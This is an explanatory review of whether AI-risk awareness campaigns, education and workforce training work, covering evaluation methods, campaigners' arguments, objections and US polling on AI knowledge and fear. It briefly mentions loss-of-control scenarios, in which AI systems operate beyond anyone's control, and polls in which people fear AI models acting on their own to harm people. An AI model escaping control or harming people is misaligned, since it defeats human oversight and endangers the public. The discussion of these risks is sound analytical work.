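# Awareness, education and workforce training as tools for AI safety: what the evidence shows

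## What awareness, education and training mean, and how their effects are measured

Awareness campaigns, education and workforce training aim to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by changing what people know, believe and do. They are distinct from technical research on AI systems and from regulation but overlap with both, since engineers need training and many campaigns seek support for new laws. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by an international team, lists public education among the measures that could make societies more resilient to harm from AI, but finds little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work.

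As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The best AI agents (systems that use tools and pursue goals with little human oversight) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who approves this work has far more to check than someone reading a single chatbot answer.

### Risk and awareness

AI risk is the chance of harm from AI systems, ranging from a wrong answer to a large-scale catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use (such as fraud and cyberattacks), malfunctions (such as unreliable answers) and systemic risks (such as disruption of the labour market). Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control. In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

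The awareness that researchers can measure is whether a person has heard of a risk and believes it is real. A person can be aware in this sense without knowing how the risk arises. Awareness of one risk also does not necessarily carry over to another. For example, someone who worries about AI causing human extinction may still paste a chatbot's answer into an email without reading it.

### Campaigns, courses and the people they are for

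An awareness campaign tries to reach many people briefly. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme large-scale risks from technology, launched one called Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reported that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Because the campaign aimed to rally support for regulating AI, its success would show up in public opinion and eventually in legislation, but hardly at all in how carefully people read a chatbot's output.

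Education and training take longer and reach fewer people. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) uses "education" to mean theoretical learning, for example at a university, and "training" to mean learning practical skills, for example in a course provided by an employer. A recent example from school education is the AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary schools, which the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development presented on 18 June 2026. *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* (European Commission) lists 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) explains that pupils are also meant to learn when not to use AI.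 Education also includes specialist courses for adults, such as a 12-week German online course on AI in medicine, discussed below.

One small example of workforce training is a three-day AI curriculum in the Netherlands that was compulsory for the radiologists who took it. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025 and required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure what the European Commission describes as a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff.

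Some programmes fit more than one of these categories. *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026), a slide deck from the AI Safety Awareness Project, a US nonprofit that runs community workshops, gives the intended sequence as knowledge, then opinion, then voice. The workshop starts by teaching participants and, if it works, leads them to take part in politics.

The usual audiences are the public, policymakers, business leaders, the people who build AI and the people who use it at work. The same fact can call for quite different responses from each. For example, chatbots sometimes invent legal citations, and *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) notes that invented citations have reached real court proceedings. A lawyer who learns this can look up every case before filing, and the head of the law firm can allow time for that. An engineer can change the system so that it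 links to its sources, a legislator can write a disclosure rule, and a voter can press for one. Researchers often use "practitioner" for anyone who builds, deploys or professionally uses AI systems. Because that includes both the engineer and the lawyer, it matters which of them a study recruited.

### A clerk checks a summary

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office decides claims with the help of AI summaries of claimants' letters. One claimant writes that they lost their job on 13 March, but the summary gives the date as 3 March. Specialists call an error like this a hallucination, meaning inaccurate information that an AI system presents as fact.

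Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong, as the clerk would by accepting the wrong date. Under-reliance means rejecting the system's advice when it is right, as the clerk would by throwing out the next summary because of that mistake, even though it is accurate. (Older research on automation calls roughly these two failures "misuse" and "disuse", which is confusing now that misuse of AI usually means fraud or attack.) The desirable middle is appropriate reliance, in which a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

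Over-reliance often stems from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. A clerk with strong automation bias might open the letter, see "13 March", and still keep the machine's date because the clerk assumes the system is usually right. Over-reliance can also happen without this bias, for example when the clerk has no access to the letter.

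*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. The two do not always match. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. A course could lower the trust the clerk reports on a questionnaire without changing how the clerk handles claims.

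It could also make the handling of claims worse. Say the AI gets 10 summaries in 100 wrong, and the clerk accepts all 100, including the 10 errors. After a course on hallucinations, the clerk becomes suspicious and rejects 30 summaries, but has not learned to tell good from bad. The rejections therefore fall at random, on about 3 of the wrong summaries and 27 of the right ones. An evaluator who counts only over-reliance would see it drop from 10 cases to 7 and could report a success, missing the rise in under-reliance from 0 to 27 and any harm that follows. Whether the office is better off depends on what the clerk does after rejecting a summary. Going back to the letter and reading it properly takes time, while relying on memory or guesswork may introduce new errors. Such errors did occur in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time and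 people who overrode it introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one.

The clerk needs AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them accordingly. Definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues describe it roughly as the ability to use AI tools effectively and beneficially. The European Commission's school framework includes attitudes as well as knowledge and skills. The legal definition in the AI Act, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* guidance reproduces for German organisations, includes awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms, so in European law awareness is part of literacy.

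Woods and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of AI courses for health workers and students and found no single framework that covered the outcomes, so they combined three. Most of the studies relied on unvalidated scales of confidence or readiness, and only six tested knowledge or skill. A finding that a course improved AI literacy can therefore mean that participants know more, or only that they feel more confident, which might not help a clerk prone to automation bias.

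### Four outcome levels

The standard scheme for evaluating training comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, an American training specialist who published it in 1959 as a series of four articles. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels™*, restate it fifty years on. Applied to AI safety, it looks like this:

| Outcome level | Kirkpatrick's word | What an evaluator tries to find out | In the clerk's office |
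|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Reaction | Did participants like the training and find it relevant? | Ratings on a feedback form |
| Knowledge | Learning | Did they gain the intended knowledge, skills and attitudes? | Quiz scores before and after |
| Behaviour | Behavior | Do they apply it back on the job? | Share of wrong summaries caught, and of right ones rejected |
| Harm | Results | Did the outcome that the training was for come about? | Claims wrongly refused or paid |

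Kirkpatrick's "results" were business results such as productivity. For safety training the result that matters is less harm.

A course can do well on satisfaction and knowledge and achieve nothing further. Suppose the clerk's office runs a two-hour session. Participants give it high marks, and their average score on a quiz about AI errors rises from 55% to 85%. But the clerk has 80 claims to decide in a day, and comparing a summary with its letter takes four minutes, so checking them all would take five hours and twenty minutes. Within a fortnight the clerk has stopped checking, despite knowing that the summaries contain mistakes. The course has not changed the clerk's behaviour, so it has not reduced the number of people wrongly refused.

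Even a change in behaviour might not lower the number. The clerk might check names and dates reliably while the serious errors are omissions, such as a medical condition missing from the summary. Or a supervisor might already have been catching the wrong dates later in the process, in which case the clerk's checks would prevent few additional errors.

Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick report research by a colleague, Sandy Almeida, that fits the first half of this account. Satisfaction correlated with learning, and behaviour with results, but there was no significant correlation between learning and behaviour, the step where a sceptic would expect training to fail. The Kirkpatricks give no data or sample size, and they sell consulting on what should happen after a course, so this is weak evidence at most.

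Few studies measure effects beyond that step. Of the 27 in the review by Woods and colleagues, 19 measured satisfaction or similar reactions, 21 measured attitudes or knowledge, two measured behaviour, and none measured changes in an organisation or benefits to patients. The two behaviour studies had 18 learners in total and looked at whether they took up AI research, started workplace projects or pursued further study. None of the 27 studies counted how often trained doctors caught an AI system's mistakes. Other medical education shows a similar pattern. *Use of Digital Technology for Developing Communication Skills* reviewed 121 studies, of which six measured behaviour in clinical practice and one measured outcomes for patients. The reasons are usually practical. The evaluation in *Primary care online training on multifactorial breast cancer risk* did not go beyond knowledge because measuring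 the later levels required long-term, real-world conditions that did not yet exist.

Many experiments on AI advice measure something between knowledge and behaviour, because participants make decisions with an AI system's help but in an exercise that the researchers set up. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness*, a review of emergency training, adds a level for this called "applied learning", which covers performance in a simulation that assessors judge against an external standard. Such performance is better evidence than a quiz score, but it does not show how a clerk with 80 claims to process would behave at work.

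Effects on harm are harder to measure for catastrophic risks, because researchers cannot count extinctions that did not happen the way they can count wrongly refused claims. Researchers studying a campaign or a course for engineers could at most observe an earlier effect, such as a new law or a changed laboratory practice, and would have to argue that it reduces the risk.

### What each kind of study can establish

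A survey records what people say at one time. If the sample is well drawn, it can show how common a belief is, and repeated surveys can track a trend. Surveys are weak evidence about causes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. Heavy use may erode critical thinking, or people who think less critically may use AI more. Survey results can also be distorted by self-selection, which occurs when people who answer differ from those who don't. For example, engineers who worry about AI risk may be more likely than their colleagues to open a survey invitation with "AI risk" in the subject line.

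In a before-and-after study, researchers measure the same people before and after a course. Without a comparison group, they can't tell whether the course caused any change, since participants may have read the news in the meantime or remembered the quiz. Dropout makes the results even harder to interpret. Of 93 people in the German online course mentioned above, 28 finished. We can infer little from a gain among those 28 about the other 65, who may have left because they were learning nothing.

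A randomised trial deals with both self-selection and outside events by assigning people to groups by chance. If the groups are large enough and one does better afterwards, researchers can attribute the difference to the treatment. This reasoning applies only to factors that were randomly assigned. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correction took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes toward AI. An experimenter can randomly assign the effort required, but participants already have their attitudes when they arrive, so the finding about attitudes is a correlation.

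Whether a study is randomised also doesn't determine which level of outcome it measures. Even a flawless randomised trial may measure only quiz results. To measure harm, a benefits agency could in principle train the staff of half its offices, chosen at random, and compare wrongly refused claims between the two groups a year later. None of the 27 studies that Woods and colleagues found was randomised.

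Finally, organisations keep programme records of money spent, places filled, videos watched, signatures collected and the jobs that graduates went on to take. These records can show that a programme took place and roughly how far it reached. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, announced its support for Team Human, a campaign in which video creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their audiences to sign a call for a global slowdown in AI development. A person who follows three of the creators may be counted three times in that total, and a subscriber may never have watched the video. The signatures are stronger evidence because signing is an act, but the count would include people who wanted a slowdown before the campaign began.

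## The argument that awareness and education reduce AI risk, and the objections to it

Campaigners and governments tend to combine five arguments for awareness and education, though any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right. The arguments are that informed voters press for rules, informed officials write better rules, trained developers make safer systems, trained users catch errors, and education produces more safety researchers.

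### Voters and officials

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by people who run campaigns, gives the fullest version of the voter argument. It starts from the premise that elected politicians respond to public demand, but mostly on issues the public ranks as important, which political scientists call salient. When an issue's salience is low, elites and institutions settle policy, and on AI that leaves the technology lobby in a strong position. Polls already find broad support for strong regulation, but when people in five countries ranked their problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If this is right, campaigns gain little by increasing support for regulation and instead have to make AI an issue that can lose politicians votes.

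PauseAI's *Theory of Change* applies similar reasoning to an international treaty. The group wants governments to halt work on the most capable AI systems until it is safe and under democratic control, and believes a treaty needs public awareness, public support and politicians who feel responsible. An appeal for funding, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, reports that a member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

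Trippenbach and colleagues and PauseAI both cite historical precedents. Trippenbach and colleagues point to films such as *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about climate change, and to research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy outcome since 1945. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because by their own account the films raised salience and mobilised people, which are only intermediate steps in the causal chain. A list of successful films also leaves out the failures, and the figure of 300 groups means little without the number that tried. Trippenbach and colleagues concede in a footnote that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, when schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many adults remembered the bombing of their own cities, but there has been no comparable event involving loss of control over AI.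 PauseAI's precedents are the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer). These show that governments can ban a technology, but no government expected blinding lasers or CFCs to determine which country led the world economy.

The strong form of the argument about officials comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a US nonprofit that wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI holds that policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone. Otherwise, it expects the usual bargaining to reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise.

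DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, ask for much less. They argue that most policymakers cannot judge whether an AI technology is safe and have to depend on experts, but would also do better with some general understanding of the existing rules. Officials who are alarmed by a technology they don't understand can write useless rules, and the paper's cautionary example is the early railway. Some people feared that riding on a fast train, or even watching one, could cause mental unrest, and regulators considered six-foot walls along the tracks.

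Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, has tried to improve UK parliamentarians' understanding of AI risk by briefing them in person. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80–85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. One assumed that if a company built a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. One in three of those briefed later supported a public statement that named extinction as a risk. However, all of them had agreed to a meeting, so the same briefing might persuade a smaller share of the rest of Parliament.

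By February 2026 the number of supporters had passed 100. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that growth was slow up to about 40 or 50 names, then sped up because supporters introduced colleagues and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. ControlAI calls this building "common knowledge". This pattern suggests that the later signatures owed at least as much to colleagues' example as to the content of a briefing.

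MIRI's conditional argument assumes that officials who understood the risk would act on it. PauseAI, which wants much the same policy, is doubtful. In explaining why there is no pause yet, it says that the economic and strategic benefits of AI might still make politicians who are aware of the risks unwilling to slow it down at home. US congressman Ted Lieu's record is consistent with that doubt. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Lieu had declared himself "freaked out" by frontier AI systems and called for regulation, but a year later, during a lobbying effort led by IBM and Meta, he was unconvinced that Congress must crack down on advanced AI. Lobbyists may have changed his mind, or he may have learned more and disagreed. Advocates of briefings usually overlook the second possibility, that a better-informed official may conclude they are wrong.

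### Builders, users and researchers

European legislators argued in Recital 20 of the EU AI Act that AI literacy should protect health, safety and fundamental rights by letting people make informed decisions. That can mean developers applying a system's technical elements correctly and users interpreting its output suitably.

The argument for training the engineers who build AI assumes that they lack some safety knowledge, that their employers will let them act on it once they have it, and that the resulting fix will work. The first assumption is plausible for a firm that adds a chatbot to its hospital software. It is much less plausible for the leading AI laboratories. PauseAI concedes that staff there tend to understand the risks already but have strong incentives to work on capabilities. A course cannot do much for people who already know what it teaches and have a release date to meet.

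Jaidka and Cai describe user literacy as the slowest layer of defence to build and the most durable. A user who switches to another chatbot loses features such as links to sources but keeps the habit of checking answers. Training has to raise both the ability to check an answer and the motivation to do so. An experienced lawyer in a hurry, for example, has the ability but may lack the motivation.

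Fewer people explicitly make the argument about researchers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei is encouraged by the thousands of people who have devoted their careers to understanding and steering AI models, and he sees a good chance that their work will produce results in time to matter. Amodei runs Anthropic, which employs some of these people and sells AI models. *Helping citizens understand AI*, published on the EU's official data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that the EU is working to train and attract more researchers and professionals. But this plan is for AI talent in general, and many of the skills that make a model safer also help to make one more powerful.

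MIRI has moved in the other direction, and after years of technical research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), it now gives priority to policy and communications. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that MIRI expects the world to change course only after further shifts in public opinion. MIRI and Amodei disagree largely about whether there is time to solve the technical problem before dangerous systems arrive. More researchers help if there is, but someone who doubts it will want to slow the systems down instead.

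### Multiplying out the user argument

Suppose training reaches 30% of users, half of those understand it, a fifth of those who understand it change what they do, and the change prevents a tenth of their failures. The effect on total failures is the product of the four numbers:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

In a hypothetical organisation of 10,000 people, each person makes ten AI-related mistakes a year. 3,000 of them take a course on AI, 1,500 understand it and 300 work differently afterwards. Each of those 300 then makes nine mistakes a year instead of ten, so the organisation's total falls from 100,000 to 99,700.

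These invented figures illustrate what limits the course's effect. Extending the course to everybody would raise the effect only to 1%. If everybody also understood it, the effect would be 2%, and if everybody then acted on it, 10%. More outreach cannot raise the effect above 10%, so a programme with poor techniques for catching errors gains little from a larger audience. A change to the tool that prevented a tenth of everyone's failures would achieve the same 10% immediately, without a course.

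The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly among people, which may not be true. If the 300 people who changed their behaviour had been making a third of all the mistakes, the total would fall by about 3%. If they were already careful, as volunteers for a safety course might be, it would fall by less than 0.3%. Even 300 fewer mistakes a year could be worth the price of a cheap course, particularly where a mistake means someone loses a benefit.

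### Why a rule does not multiply out this way

A law can work without most people understanding it. Suppose a bill needs 201 votes in a legislature of 400 members. If 190 already support it, persuading 11 more changes the law for the whole country. But if only 100 support it, a campaign that persuades 90 more still leaves the bill 11 votes short. Once the bill passes, it also covers people who opposed the campaign or never heard of it.

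Amodei proposes a rule of this kind in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The duty would fall on the few companies that train such models, and it would change what everyone else can use.

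If a rule prevented 10% of failures, a campaign that raised the chance of the rule passing by three percentage points would prevent 0.3% of failures on average, the same as the training programme. The country would actually get either the full 10% reduction or none, so a campaign can look like a waste of money until shortly before it succeeds.

A bad rule also binds everyone. Amodei argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have created paperwork while missing the most important risks, and that disclosure rules were the better choice until the dangers were clearer. His company would have had to obey the stricter laws, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Public pressure is also a poor guide to what a rule should contain. For instance, Amodei considers worries about data centres' water use misguided. Voters can force a law through, but someone else has to draft it, so the argument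 about voters depends on the argument about officials.

### The deficit model

The oldest objection comes from research on science communication. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published the Bodmer report on the public understanding of science. Critics came to call the thinking behind such efforts the deficit model, in which experts fill gaps in lay people's knowledge with facts, and better attitudes, better conduct and more trust follow. Social Science Space (2014) reports that one critic compared this approach to an English tourist in a Spanish bar who speaks no Spanish and just shouts louder. After 2000, following a House of Lords report called *Science and Society*, official British thinking turned towards "public engagement".

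Nerlich (2017) looked for the origin of the phrase and found one of the earliest statements in a 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne. They mentioned but did not quote the Bodmer report, and illustrated the view they were attacking with a passage from an unrelated book on the risks of power production. The critics may therefore have described a tidier model than the one its supposed followers believed.

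Even so, facts often affect people's attitudes less than whom they trust and what they already believe. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a search page showed them an AI-written summary, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in only 1% of visits, though many of them presumably knew how to check the sources. A parliamentarian made a similar point to García Martínez during a briefing: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

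Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, suggest that the deficit model survives so much criticism because scientists' training leads them to expect the public to process information rationally. Others defend part of the model. *Why does the idea of the public deficit always return* gives it a "necessary, though not sufficient" role in science communication. *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Science Communication*, argues that blanket warnings against the model prevent careful discussion of what different kinds of information can do.

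That reply seems right. Information about AI should help most where a particular false belief keeps people from acting, as with the parliamentarian who counted on company boards, and least where people already know but something else stops them, such as a deadline in a laboratory or the lack of anything obvious to do next. García Martínez's remedy was to bring up practical steps earlier in the meeting.

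### Warnings that speed up the race

To an investor, a warning that AI may soon outthink every human also describes a very valuable product. Amodei calls the technology "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". When *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared in January 2026, Quartz conceded that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot on the same day.

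García Martínez hears a version of this from parliamentarians, who suspect that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. The usual answer in briefings is that the warnings also come from scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and from employees who were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it does not address the worry about consequences, because an honest warning can start a race as easily as a cynical one. For years, some people in AI safety avoided talking to the public because they feared starting such a race.

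The better reply is that the race would now continue without the publicity. PauseAI observes that companies already know what the best model is worth and governments already see strategic power in leading. Investors would probably learn little from another warning in late 2026, though they might have learned a good deal from the same warning ten years earlier. The policy a warning recommends may matter more now. A government has little reason to hurry if it hears that nobody can control AI and everyone must stop. Amodei's argument that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states while building AI carefully gives governments considerable reason to hurry, even though he also calls for regulation.

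### Blame and safer design

Jaidka and Cai favour literacy but argue that misplaced trust in chatbots is a design problem before it is a user problem. Chatbots give people strong reasons to believe an answer and weak means of checking it. Designers created that gap, and users cannot close it through their own effort. A course can make this worse. Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that hides the original letter, then sends its clerks to a two-hour session about AI errors. When a claimant wrongly loses an allowance, the office can use the attendance sheet to show that it trained its staff. The law does not rule this out, because Article 4 of the EU AI Act now requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

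Training may also weaken political pressure. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A government that responds to public anxiety with free courses could reinforce that view.

Jaidka and Cai reply with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which every layer of defence has holes but a hazard seldom gets through all of them. Good design protects people who would never check, and literacy helps where the design fails. This is persuasive as a description of an ideal system, but it is less useful to a manager who can fund only one layer this year, and safety specialists in other fields generally rank training below safer design.

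### Alarm and resignation

The last objection is that frightened people may give up or stop paying attention. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory from psychology, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message. They expect this reaction to weaken warnings about extinction, and extinction messages came last in their survey test. A former schoolteacher who joined MIRI's communications team writes in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that the enemy is apathy, including a "come-what-may acceptance" of whatever AI brings.

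Some politicians reach the same conclusion. García Martínez has heard them ask how governments that cannot keep videos of suicides off the internet could manage something as powerful as advanced AI. The reply is that this difficulty is why they should act before the technology is released. That is a fair argument, though it is weaker for systems already in use than for those that do not exist yet.

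Advocates sometimes give readers reasons for resignation. Amodei tells readers that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" and then asks them for courage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling his essay a "possibly futile" attempt to wake humanity up. People who have worked on this problem mostly suggest pairing the warning with something readers can do, which is also the usual remedy for the deficit model. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works.

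### What to look for in the evidence

Events, rather than campaigning, may explain much of what campaigners count as success. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI helped to move Parliament. Amodei says American policymakers became more open largely because the evidence had become undeniable, above all the hacking ability of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Incidents and briefings also tend to coincide. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes plans for a closed-door session for lawmakers whose speakers would include someone who had helped investigate a recent AI hacking incident.

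If briefings have an effect of their own, legislators who received one should change their positions before an incident, or change them more after it, compared with similar colleagues who did not. If only events have an effect, both groups should change their positions at the same time and by the same amount.

The objections can also be tested. If warnings intensify the AI race, investment in AI should rise more after a prominent warning than after equally prominent AI news without one. If training takes the place of better design, employers that buy courses should spend less on fixing their tools than employers that don't. If alarm makes people fatalistic, those who hear frightening messages should be more likely to say that nothing can help, and less likely to sign petitions or write to officials.

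| Argument | What should happen if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | AI climbs in people's ranking of important problems, and laws follow where it climbs most | Concern stays high for years, AI stays low in the ranking and few laws pass |
| Officials | Briefed legislators back better-aimed rules than similar colleagues, and still do so after meeting lobbyists | They sign statements but vote like everyone else |
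| Builders | Trained teams fix more hazards than comparable teams with the same deadlines | Engineers pass the safety test and ship the same product |
| Users | Weeks later, at a normal workload, trained users reject more wrong answers and no more right ones | They reject more of both, or stop checking |
| Researchers | Graduates do safety work that nobody would otherwise have done, and developers adopt the results | They would have done it anyway, or they move to making models more capable |

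## Surveys of the public: what people know and what they fear

The argument about voters depends on people ranking AI high among their problems, and the argument about users depends on people knowing how AI goes wrong. A poll finding that most people are worried about AI doesn't establish either one. Polls can measure concern, factual knowledge or priority, and American polls from late 2025 and 2026 gave quite different results depending on which of these they measured.

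### What people know

Nearly all US adults have heard of AI, but they associate it with different things. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 96% of the 5,119 US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February 2026 had heard or read at least a little about AI. Some 48% had heard "a lot", up from 26% in 2022. When asked which technology came to mind first, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

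*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked 2,519 US adults about eight statements on AI errors between 7 and 16 October 2025. Most (65.6%) agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 53.3% had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. But only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", and 39.7% said they knew what people meant by it. Some people who already know that chatbots make mistakes would therefore not understand a public warning about hallucinations.

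Scores were mostly lower where the right answer was to reject a false statement. While 67.6% disagreed that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet, only 50.9% disagreed that a well-written prompt always gets the truth, and 48.7% disagreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way. Most of the rest chose the neutral answer. If the benefits clerk from the earlier example believed that AI makes things up only when used in a bad way, they would see no reason to check a summary, because they had done nothing bad.

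People know much less about how a chatbot produces its answers than about what it does. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed a survey of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. While 86% knew that chatbots write text, only 28% picked the correct explanation of how they answer a question, which is by guessing what words should come next from patterns they have learned. Blind guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%. Another 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

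Regular users did no better, at 27%. Of them, 49% could say what a hallucination is, compared with 52% of non-users, a gap too small to mean much in a sample of this size. College graduates did better on that question.

Mishra suspects that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much. That is plausible, but showing it would require measuring reliance. It also seems possible to be wrong about the mechanism and right about the risk, as many people must be if 72% fail questions about the mechanism and about a third fail questions about the risk. Because some chatbots search the web before answering, the belief that they look things up is also a more understandable mistake. For the clerk, knowing that the summary may be wrong matters more than knowing why. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people in the United States and India had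 no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and used words like "thinking" and "reading" instead.

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. In March 2026, 45% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, about the same as the 47% a year before. The 28% above suggests that some of them know less than they think, but the two polls had different respondents and "a good amount" has no fixed meaning. A proper comparison needs a self-rating and a test from the same person. Eom and colleagues collected something close to both, but their report does not cross-tabulate the answers. People also admit ignorance more readily when a question is specific. In Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues' *Carnegie California AI Survey* (2025) of 1,601 Californians in June and July 2025, two thirds disagreed that they knew what personal information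 AI systems used or shared about them.

### What people fear

Roughly two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. The share was 63% in Pew's February survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and 64% in an Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in October in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The polls differed more on the other answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow, while Pew found 19% and 2%, with another 16% not sure. Offering "not sure" seems to reduce the share who answer "about right" or "too slow" but not the share who answer "too fast". YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May and a smaller share on a similar question three weeks later, so a gap of a few points between polls need not mean that opinion has changed.

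The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how US adults expect AI to affect 13 areas of life, based on two waves of a panel with about 1,300 people in each. In June and July 2026, 69% expected AI to be bad for privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16% in the spring wave.

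The 13 areas do not include loss of human control, but two autumn polls asked questions closer to that topic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults interviewed on 16–18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is weaker evidence of catastrophic fears than it sounds, because a person might want human control over a benefits decision without having thought about extinction.

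People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of respondents chose one of the top two risk levels for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. General concern about AI may therefore not make users more careful, since the people who have to check a chatbot's answers tend to feel safe.

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. In the survey, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products made them nervous, so at least 11% said both. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous. Only 31% of Americans trusted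 their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore.

Part of the difference between countries may come from who answers online surveys. In a separate 47-country survey that Stanford HAI also uses, the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. The researchers who ran it say that differences between countries remained after they allowed for age and education.

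### How AI ranks against other problems

People can worry about many issues at once, so concern about AI doesn't necessarily make it a priority. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published a month before the November elections, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, between gun policy and the size of the federal government. The economy ranked first, at 84%. Supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important (54%) than supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

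Even the 44% figure overstates AI's priority for voters, because they could call all 16 issues very important. AI does worse when people have to rank their problems, as in the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports what adults in 107 countries and areas see as their country's most pressing problem, and the top answers were the economy, work, governance and safety. Some people who answered "work" may have been worried about AI, but a politician reading the results would see a worry about jobs.

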